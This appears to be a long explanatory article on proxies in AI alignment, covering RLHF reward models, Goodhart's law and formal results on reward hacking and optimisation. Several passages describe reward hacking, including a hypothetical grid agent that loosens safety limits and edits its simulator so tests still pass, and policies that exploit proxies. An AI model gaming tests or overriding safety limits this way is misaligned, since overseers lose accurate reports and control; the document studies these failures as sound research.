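# Proxies in AI alignment: training, testing and regulating AI by measures that may prove wrong

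## Why alignment works through proxies

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. Most of the practical work is training, which needs a number that goes up when the system does better. The *target* is what people want from the system. Usually nobody can measure it in full, so developers choose something they can measure and train on that. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target in training, testing or law.

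People used proxies long before AI. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives some familiar examples, such as measuring education by test scores, health by step counts and welfare by gross domestic product. AI developers use proxies both to train models and to test them. Legislators cannot measure how dangerous a model will be, so some of them write rules based on the amount of computation used to train it. Whether these proxies work depends on how closely they follow their targets, and on whether they still do so once people start optimizing for them.

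### How developers train and test a chat model

A chat model begins as a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a new version of ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because mathematically it is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A score used this way is a *reward signal*. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and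 whether users like the answer, and acknowledges that defining the right set is difficult.

People cannot rate every response that a training run produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters therefore compare a limited number of responses in pairs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which response the raters would choose. The reward model then scores the policy's output throughout training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and two related ones. The first replaces the human raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper to scale, but the score then approximates another model's estimate of what people like, including anything that model overlooks. The second uses automatic checks, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics. These checks are objective but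 narrow. A correct final answer earns the reward even if the model guessed it and made up the reasoning.

Testing adds other proxies. Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model on collections of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and openly treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Staff who know the company's guidelines for model behaviour also talk to the model, in what they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block the launch. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, with a small number of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of usage. This step is the closest to real life, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone was better off.

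### The chain from a person's interest to a score

Suppose a man asks a chat model whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets now that his readings are normal. On reflection, he would want to stay well and to understand the choice. During training, a rater who has never met him reads two replies to a similar question, thinks for a minute or two and picks one. The reward model learns to predict that pick from the text alone, and the policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. The policy is therefore trained on a prediction of the rater's quick judgement, which is itself a proxy for what the man would want on reflection.

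Each replacement introduces its own errors. The rater may know little about blood pressure, or may favor a reply for its confident tone. The reward model may mispredict the rater, especially on replies unlike any that raters compared. Fixing one kind of error doesn't fix the other. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would still reproduce their medical mistakes.

Even the start of the chain is unclear. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict in a single conversation. The man's revealed preference, the one his choices show, may be for the reply that lets him stop the tablets, but his interest is in not having a stroke. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long 2024 study, reports an emerging consensus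 that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that people come to prefer what they are used to. A rater's choice between two replies is also a sort of revealed preference, but it is the rater's rather than the user's.

Developers almost always pool the choices of many raters to train a reward model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and cite a proof that the pooling is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. The reward model's score is therefore something like the result of an election among the raters, who did not include the man with the tablets.

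In testing, benchmark tasks stand in for real use, and a single score stands in for the results on those tasks. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. It covers only the parts of real use that its designers thought to include and knew how to score. For instance, a medical benchmark might consist of multiple-choice exam questions, although people who ask a chat model about their health don't usually give it answers to choose from. Thousands of results are then averaged into one score, so two models with the same score may fail on quite different questions.

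### Why developers cannot train on the target itself

The simplest reason for using proxies is cost. Wang and colleagues write that true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety have no simple definition that a program could apply. A doctor with the man's history could properly judge the reply about the tablets, but no developer can arrange such a review for every response in a training run.

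Nobody can write the target down, either. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. The goal of driving safely and comfortably is easy to understand, but nobody knows how to express it fully as a loss function, the quantity that training reduces. Developers often train the car to imitate human drivers instead. But many human drivers roll slowly through stop signs, and a good imitator will do the same.

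What developers want from a model also depends partly on the future. Users will ask things that no developer has imagined, and it may take years to learn whether a piece of advice was good. Economists study a similar difficulty in contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would fix the right action and the right reward for every possible state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models, where a complete contract would need a reward function with the correct value for every pair of input and output. The number of possible outputs alone makes this impossible. A model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10^470 different replies.

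Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who brought this comparison into AI alignment in 2018, were mainly interested in situations a contract doesn't cover. A builder's contract may not mention the neighbour's driveway, but the builder keeps it clear anyway because custom and law supply the missing term, and a court would read it into the contract if the builder ignored it. A reward function has no custom or law to fill its gaps, so if it leaves out the driveway, the AI isn't penalised for blocking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed studying how people connect a contract with the institutions around it, and building AI that can do the same.

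*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, points out that employees have interests of their own and machines do not. Some of the trouble between employers and employees comes from conflicting interests, whereas an incomplete reward function would mislead even a perfectly willing agent. A language model has also absorbed much custom and law from its training text, and may well keep the driveway clear without being told to. Reinforcement learning then rewards only what the signal covers, and can weaken that habit. The comparison with employment therefore explains well why specifications are incomplete, but is a weaker guide to what a particular model will do in cases its specification doesn't cover.

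### What a score leaves out

Wang and colleagues write r*(x, y) for the true value of a response y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the score that the proxy gives it. They call the difference the proxy gap:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

The size of this gap can be a misleading measure of harm. A proxy that scored every response exactly five points too low would do no harm, because it would still rank the responses correctly. A proxy does harm when it reverses the order of responses, and the survey defines reward misspecification as this kind of reversal.

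Reversals are hard to avoid because the true value depends on many features of a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, and the evaluator picks up only some of them. The survey describes this as compression. Different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and training then does not favour the valid proof. The problem is that the proxy's score reflects too little of the response, not that it is a single number, since r* is also a single number.

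Even a feature that the proxy includes may count for almost nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two driving models, one of which imitates people better on wide, empty roads and worse in rare emergencies. To take invented figures, suppose that a hazard appears in one scene out of 10,000, and that a model assigns only a 50 per cent probability to steering around it. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this adds about 0.69 to the loss in that scene and 0.00007 to the average. Reducing the loss by 0.0001 per scene on ordinary roads more than offsets that, so a car with an even chance of hitting the obstacle can score better than a safer one.

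The same example shows that a proxy includes the choice of data as well as the scoring rule. The two researchers mention a cow-detection program trained only on pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may learn to rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. No change to the scoring rule would reveal this, since every test picture has grass.

### Omitted features, simplified weights and correlation

Neth distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can differ from the target. A *subset proxy* omits features. If true utility u depends on n features of the world, the proxy û depends on only k < n of them. Step count is a subset proxy for health because it reflects exercise but not sleep or blood pressure. A reward for the correct final answer to a mathematics problem is another, because it does not depend on the reasoning.

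A proxy may include all the relevant features but simplify their weights. Suppose the true value of an answer is 3 × correctness + brevity, but the developer does not know about the 3 and adds the two features equally. An answer with correctness 2 and brevity 1 is worth 7, and an answer with correctness 1 and brevity 3 is worth 6. The unweighted sum scores them 3 and 4, so the worse answer wins even though the proxy includes both features. Developers who combine several reward signals run the same risk, and OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour.

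A *correlated proxy* tends to rise and fall with its target but need not share any feature with it. Training computation, a count of arithmetic operations, is one such proxy for the harm a model might do. The count contains no part of that harm, but models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Thumbs-up clicks are another example. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer.

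A reward model can have all of these defects at once, and each needs a different repair. An omitted feature requires a new measurement, while a wrong weight requires a change to the formula. With a correlated proxy, someone has to keep checking that the correlation still holds. Neth mostly analyses subset proxies, for which there are theorems about when maximising the proxy makes things worse.

### Goodhart's law

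Correlations have a habit of failing just when people start to use them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed this in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his original wording, according to which a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the later paraphrase, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" there means a number that somebody is trying to reach, which in the vocabulary of alignment is the proxy.)

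In machine learning, the pressure on a proxy comes from training. Wang and colleagues describe what usually happens in RLHF. Early on, responses with higher scores are better. As optimisation continues, the policy moves towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends more and more on surface features such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. Raters had liked those features in good answers, but the policy can now produce them in answers that aren't good.

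Goodhart's law describes a tendency, so it does not imply that every proxy is useless, and it does not give the point at which a measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the name to cases in which people have used a metric so much that optimising it further is ineffective or harmful, so a good deal of optimisation may be useful before that point. Neth notes that a proxy lets people make decisions even when the true value is too complicated to measure, so it is far from clear that proxies are bad on balance.

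### Proof checking as an exception

The measure and the goal can be the same in at least one task: proving a precisely stated theorem when a computer program checks the proof. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, then the only way to pass is to produce a valid proof, which is the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present this as an exceptional case in which the gap between objective and proxy can disappear. More training pressure does no harm here, because the policy cannot find an invalid proof that the checker would accept.

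The two researchers caution that this exception does not cover every reward used in mathematical training. An answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning can pass. Software tests resemble proof checking, but they cover only a sample of cases, while a proof covers every case in its statement. A program can therefore pass every test the developer supplied and still contain a bug on an input that nobody tried.

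Someone also has to write the formal statement to be proved. If a mathematician gets a definition slightly wrong when translating an informal question into formal language, the checker will certify a proof of the wrong theorem. And if the mathematician wanted a proof that people can learn from, validity is a subset proxy, because it omits features such as clarity.

### Are human preferences the right target?

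So far we have assumed that the target is something like what people prefer, and that the difficulty lies in measuring it. Many researchers dispute this assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use *preferentist* for the view that human values amount to preferences, that rationality means satisfying them as far as possible, and that an AI system should satisfy those of one person or of everybody. The view often goes unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

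One argument against aligning AI with human preferences begins with where preferences come from. People construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot, so a preference is only a product of what matters to them. Some choices involve values that a person cannot weigh against each other, so there is no complete ranking for a reward function to represent. Preferences also change. If they change because someone has learned a fact, an AI system could aim at what the person would want if better informed, but if the cause is addiction or an oppressive environment, more information does not settle which version of the person to serve. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that the standard repairs, such as "laundered" preferences with the biases removed, all need an outside idea of what counts as a bias, which the preferences cannot supply. A workshop paper, *Position* (2026), argues that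 even coherent and legitimate preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's social role and that the people affected should negotiate. By their standard, a good general-purpose assistant admits what it does not know about the user, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to harm others. They note that RLHF already works somewhat in this way, because raters usually judge how well a response follows instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than report what they want for themselves. Such judgements are data about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward functions for bounded tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another.

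Russell defends preferences as the target, but in *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) he defines them as rankings of complete futures, or of gambles between them, and treats behaviour only as evidence about those rankings. Taking every click at face value would be like concluding that a chess player who blunders preferred to lose, so a machine should take account of how people think and stay uncertain about what they want. Russell's answer to the charge that he intends a single official list of values, as relayed by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*, is that machines should learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer, and should treat the predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

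This is a good reply to anyone who equates preferences with clicks or ratings, but a weaker one to the argument from change. Russell asks whether a machine should help a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two, and he worries that it might change people to make them easier to satisfy. He lists these as open research problems, along with how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that no amount of evidence about preferences can solve them, and they seem to be right about this, since which changes are acceptable is a question about norms. But their own proposal has a similar gap, because somebody must still decide what a good assistant is, and people will disagree.

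Both sides treat a rater's choice as weak evidence of the target, so both need a proxy. Russell's target is how someone ranks possible futures, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' target is what a standard requires. They would therefore ask the rater different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine developers asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most users say yes. If the developers had asked whether a good assistant ought to write them, the same users might have said no, and the reward model would have learned something else.

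## When maximising a proxy lowers the true goal

A proxy that leaves something out may still be safe to use, so a designer needs to know when raising the proxy will lower the target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this question mathematically. It describes the world by a list of features, and people want more of each one. The proxy is a subset proxy, which omits some of these features. Limited resources are represented by a cost function c that rises with every feature, and a state s of the world is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0. Each feature also has a lower bound. A machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

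Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values, and users' limited attention caps the sum of the values' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every possible pair of features as the proxy, and each time true utility eventually dropped below its starting level.

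### Why omitted features end at their minimum

Their first theorem explains the fall by showing that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose the final state still had content diversity above its lower bound. The system could cut diversity slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on diversity. The cut would free some attention, which the system could use to raise revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

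The proof depends on every feature competing for the same resources. This is reasonable for space on a web page, but less obviously true of a chat model. Accuracy and helpfulness may draw on the same knowledge, and making an answer less accurate may not free any resources that would raise its score. The proof gives no reason to expect an omitted feature to fall if it uses none of these resources or helps to produce a measured feature.

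Neth works through a smaller case with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The feasible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature below zero. Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, which lowers true utility to about 4.25.

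The table follows the edge of the feasible region, where all the resources are in use.

| Beauty y | Highest feasible happiness x | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. Whether optimising the proxy lowers true utility depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but from (2, 2) it rises from 4 to 4.25. The route also affects true utility along the way. An optimiser that started at (2, 2) and used up the spare resources first would pass through (4, 2), with a total of 6, before it started cutting beauty.

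### When the loss is real

Omitting a feature from the proxy can be harmless even if optimisation drives that feature to its minimum. If true utility were x + 2y and both features required the same resources per unit, a designer could use y alone as the proxy, because putting all resources into y would also maximise true utility. Whether the omission does harm therefore depends on some further condition.

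Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. This means roughly that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or drops utility below the chosen level. Their second theorem shows that Compactness holds exactly when every subset proxy is dangerous, meaning that optimisation pushes true utility below any given level if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. In the example, if beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7. Compactness tends to hold when extra units of a feature become less valuable or require more resources, as they usually do.

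Neth has two objections to the theorem. First, it describes what would happen if lower bounds were low, and they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off because beauty cannot go below zero. Second, Compactness excludes every utility function that has a floor. If we replace x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), all states keep the same ranking and the proxy is just as misleading. But Compactness now fails, because every feasible state has a utility of at least zero and the set of feasible states is unbounded. It would be odd if proxies could do harm only in worlds where things can get infinitely bad.

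Neth offers two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy does not reach the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would. The best total without any beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at the point (3, 3), where the starting total is 6, but not at (2, 2), where it is 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases.

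Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it still holds after the change to the S-shaped function. Designers can also apply it to each feature their proxy omits, by asking whether we would be worse off than now if that feature fell to its minimum and everything else were as good as possible. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. More papers may justify some loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to nothing. Designers are most likely to omit features that nobody has thought of, and the question is harder to use for those.

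Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, about 2.4 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility at the start minus that at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Finding and maximising the true utility function instead is worthwhile only if doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss. If measuring beauty properly would use up three units of utility, the crude proxy is the better choice.

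### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

A cautious designer might want a proxy that can never mislead, however training proceeds. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether such proxies exist. Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. They write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ has

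J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. If the attic is instead worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that rewards all three equally is also unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

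These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. One policy cleans the attic on 60 per cent of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50 per cent of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy has a higher proxy reward than the second, 0.6 against 0.5, but a lower true reward, 0.6 against 1.5.

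Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward from one while lowering it from the other. They prove that, if policies can randomise freely, this is true only when the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. In all other cases, because a policy's probabilities can change by tiny amounts, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. The result holds even among only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

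A chat model's policy is also randomised, so the negative result is the relevant one. But the definition is very strict. It counts reversals that would never come up in training, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change at some cost to the dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

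### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that, in practice, a designer chooses a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that goes with good results there. They therefore define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chat model before reinforcement learning. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so the starting point is the standard, as it is in Actual Balance.

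One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which tracks journey times well when people drive normally. Optimising for average speed leads the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway speeds up and the average rises, but the drivers on the ramps never finish their journeys. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between speed and journey time was based on driving that didn't include this situation.

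Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

In the formula, each gain is the increase over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, and it increases sharply if the new policy favours behaviour that used to be very rare. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so true reward may have risen but the formula no longer guarantees it.

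The formula is a reason to train on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested several such penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
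| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chat model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In every environment the proxy alone did worse than no optimisation, and the penalised proxy did better. The last column overstates how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally cannot do. The penalised proxy can also fall well short of a policy trained directly on the true reward, which reached −2.65 in the pandemic simulator.

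In the insulin simulator, the proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost the same as the base policy, one action at a time, but over many steps it took patients far outside the healthy range of blood glucose. Penalties on the situations the policy reached improved on the base policy, but penalties on individual actions did not. This problem does not arise for a chat model that gives a single reply, but it could for an AI agent that takes many steps.

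### A geometric account of the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains why true reward often rises before it falls. In a small environment, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which at first increases the true reward too, as long as the angle between the two rewards is under 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, and this change of direction may cause true reward to fall.

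Neth's example has the same geometry, except that its edge is curved. The proxy points along x, at 45 degrees to the direction in which true utility, x + y, grows fastest. True utility rises from (2, 2) until the path reaches the edge at (4, 2), then falls.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small grid worlds, random environments and decision trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for commercial training runs, but it shows that a flawed proxy can often be maximised without a fall in true reward.

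They also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In Neth's example the threshold is sin 45°, about 0.71. At (4, 2) the next step along the edge gains only about 0.24, so the rule stops the process at the best point on that path. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against the least favourable true reward within the angle. If the designer's θ is too small, the rule may give no protection at all.

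### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The on-ramps and the missing beauty are different kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy and a goal can diverge, which can occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure is the goal plus random error, the highest scorers were partly lucky, and their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it often causes disappointment rather than harm, and anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

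*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The blocked on-ramps are another example. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, because the change may be sharp and ordinary data contain no sign of it.

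*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks does not improve their learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example closer to AI training. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.

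*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. One version is named after a possibly legendary case in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this mechanism as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warns that its findings might not hold for models that could.

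Random error alone can do serious harm if extreme errors are common enough. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ the error, and calculate the expected goal among cases whose measure exceeds a threshold m. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances of 3 and 1 respectively. For large m, the expected goal is then about 0.75m. Raising the threshold keeps raising the expected goal, although the measure becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the very top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*. Under *weak* Goodhart, the expected goal stays below some ceiling short of the goal's maximum, and under *strong* Goodhart it falls to the goal's minimum.

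The difference lies in the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes. Among the top values of the measure, a higher score then goes with a lower goal value. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, the expected goal value falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. They leave testing whether real reward models make errors like these to future work.

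### Could a fixed objective lead to catastrophe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers very capable systems with consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the performance of two agents. One agent knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other understands the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary reward function, so it may rearrange everything in ways that nobody wants.

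Their main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's wishes. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. If p is tiny, any single safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives.

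Marklund and colleagues suppose that, for a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of entries, which is more than any designer could provide. In their example, an electricity company's agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulation tests. It reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but could not list every possible trick beforehand.

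How worrying this is depends on the numbers and on one strong assumption. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the value of maximising an arbitrary reward is 0.001 (with an allowance for its spread), and p is one in a million. The minimum is then about four million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so at least four million comparisons would be needed, which is a large number but a possible one. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe or attainable outcomes are far rarer than in this example.

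The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Real reward models do generalise, though imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that p would stay small because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Their argument is doubtful for a broad group, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps running, because an agent could very likely reach at least one of them, and p would then be close to one.

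The same work includes a more hopeful theorem, which the three researchers call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can give, some proxy optimised with some level of pressure does better than an agent that knows nothing. The danger comes from optimising too hard, and the theorem does not identify the right level.

### When does the turn come?

Most of these theorems describe where optimisation ends, and a developer cannot use any of them to predict whether the next thousand training steps will help or hurt. Neth stresses that the results about omitted features hold only in the long run, and that any claim about speed would require assumptions about the path. The unhackability theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will ever go from one to the other. The catastrophe theorem assumes an agent that already maximises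 its proxy perfectly.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula do apply partway through training, but each requires a measure of how close the proxy is to the true reward (the angle θ for the rule, the correlation r for the formula). To estimate either, a developer needs at least a sample of trustworthy judgements about the target, such as careful expert reviews of a few hundred answers. Watching the proxy is not enough, because true reward can collapse suddenly while the proxy keeps rising, as it did in earlier experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues. For language models, researchers have found the point where true reward starts to fall by training against one reward model and scoring the results with a better one.

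## Building a reward model and testing it against human judgement

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a number instead of text. To build one, developers choose prompts, sample responses, collect judgements about which responses are better, and fit the model to those judgements.

The prompts should resemble what users will ask. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of human judgements, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mainly from real conversations with chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the two responses' scores serves as the comparison.

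A reward model can learn from responses written by the policy itself or by other models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built several reward models for one small policy, using a stronger reward model in place of human raters. The reward model trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76 per cent of pairs written by other models, but only 59 per cent of pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63 and 66 per cent respectively. Accuracy on the policy's own responses matters more, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model to those. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses trained the policy badly and tended to cause reward hacking.

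### Turning comparisons into scores

Most developers fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard version. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

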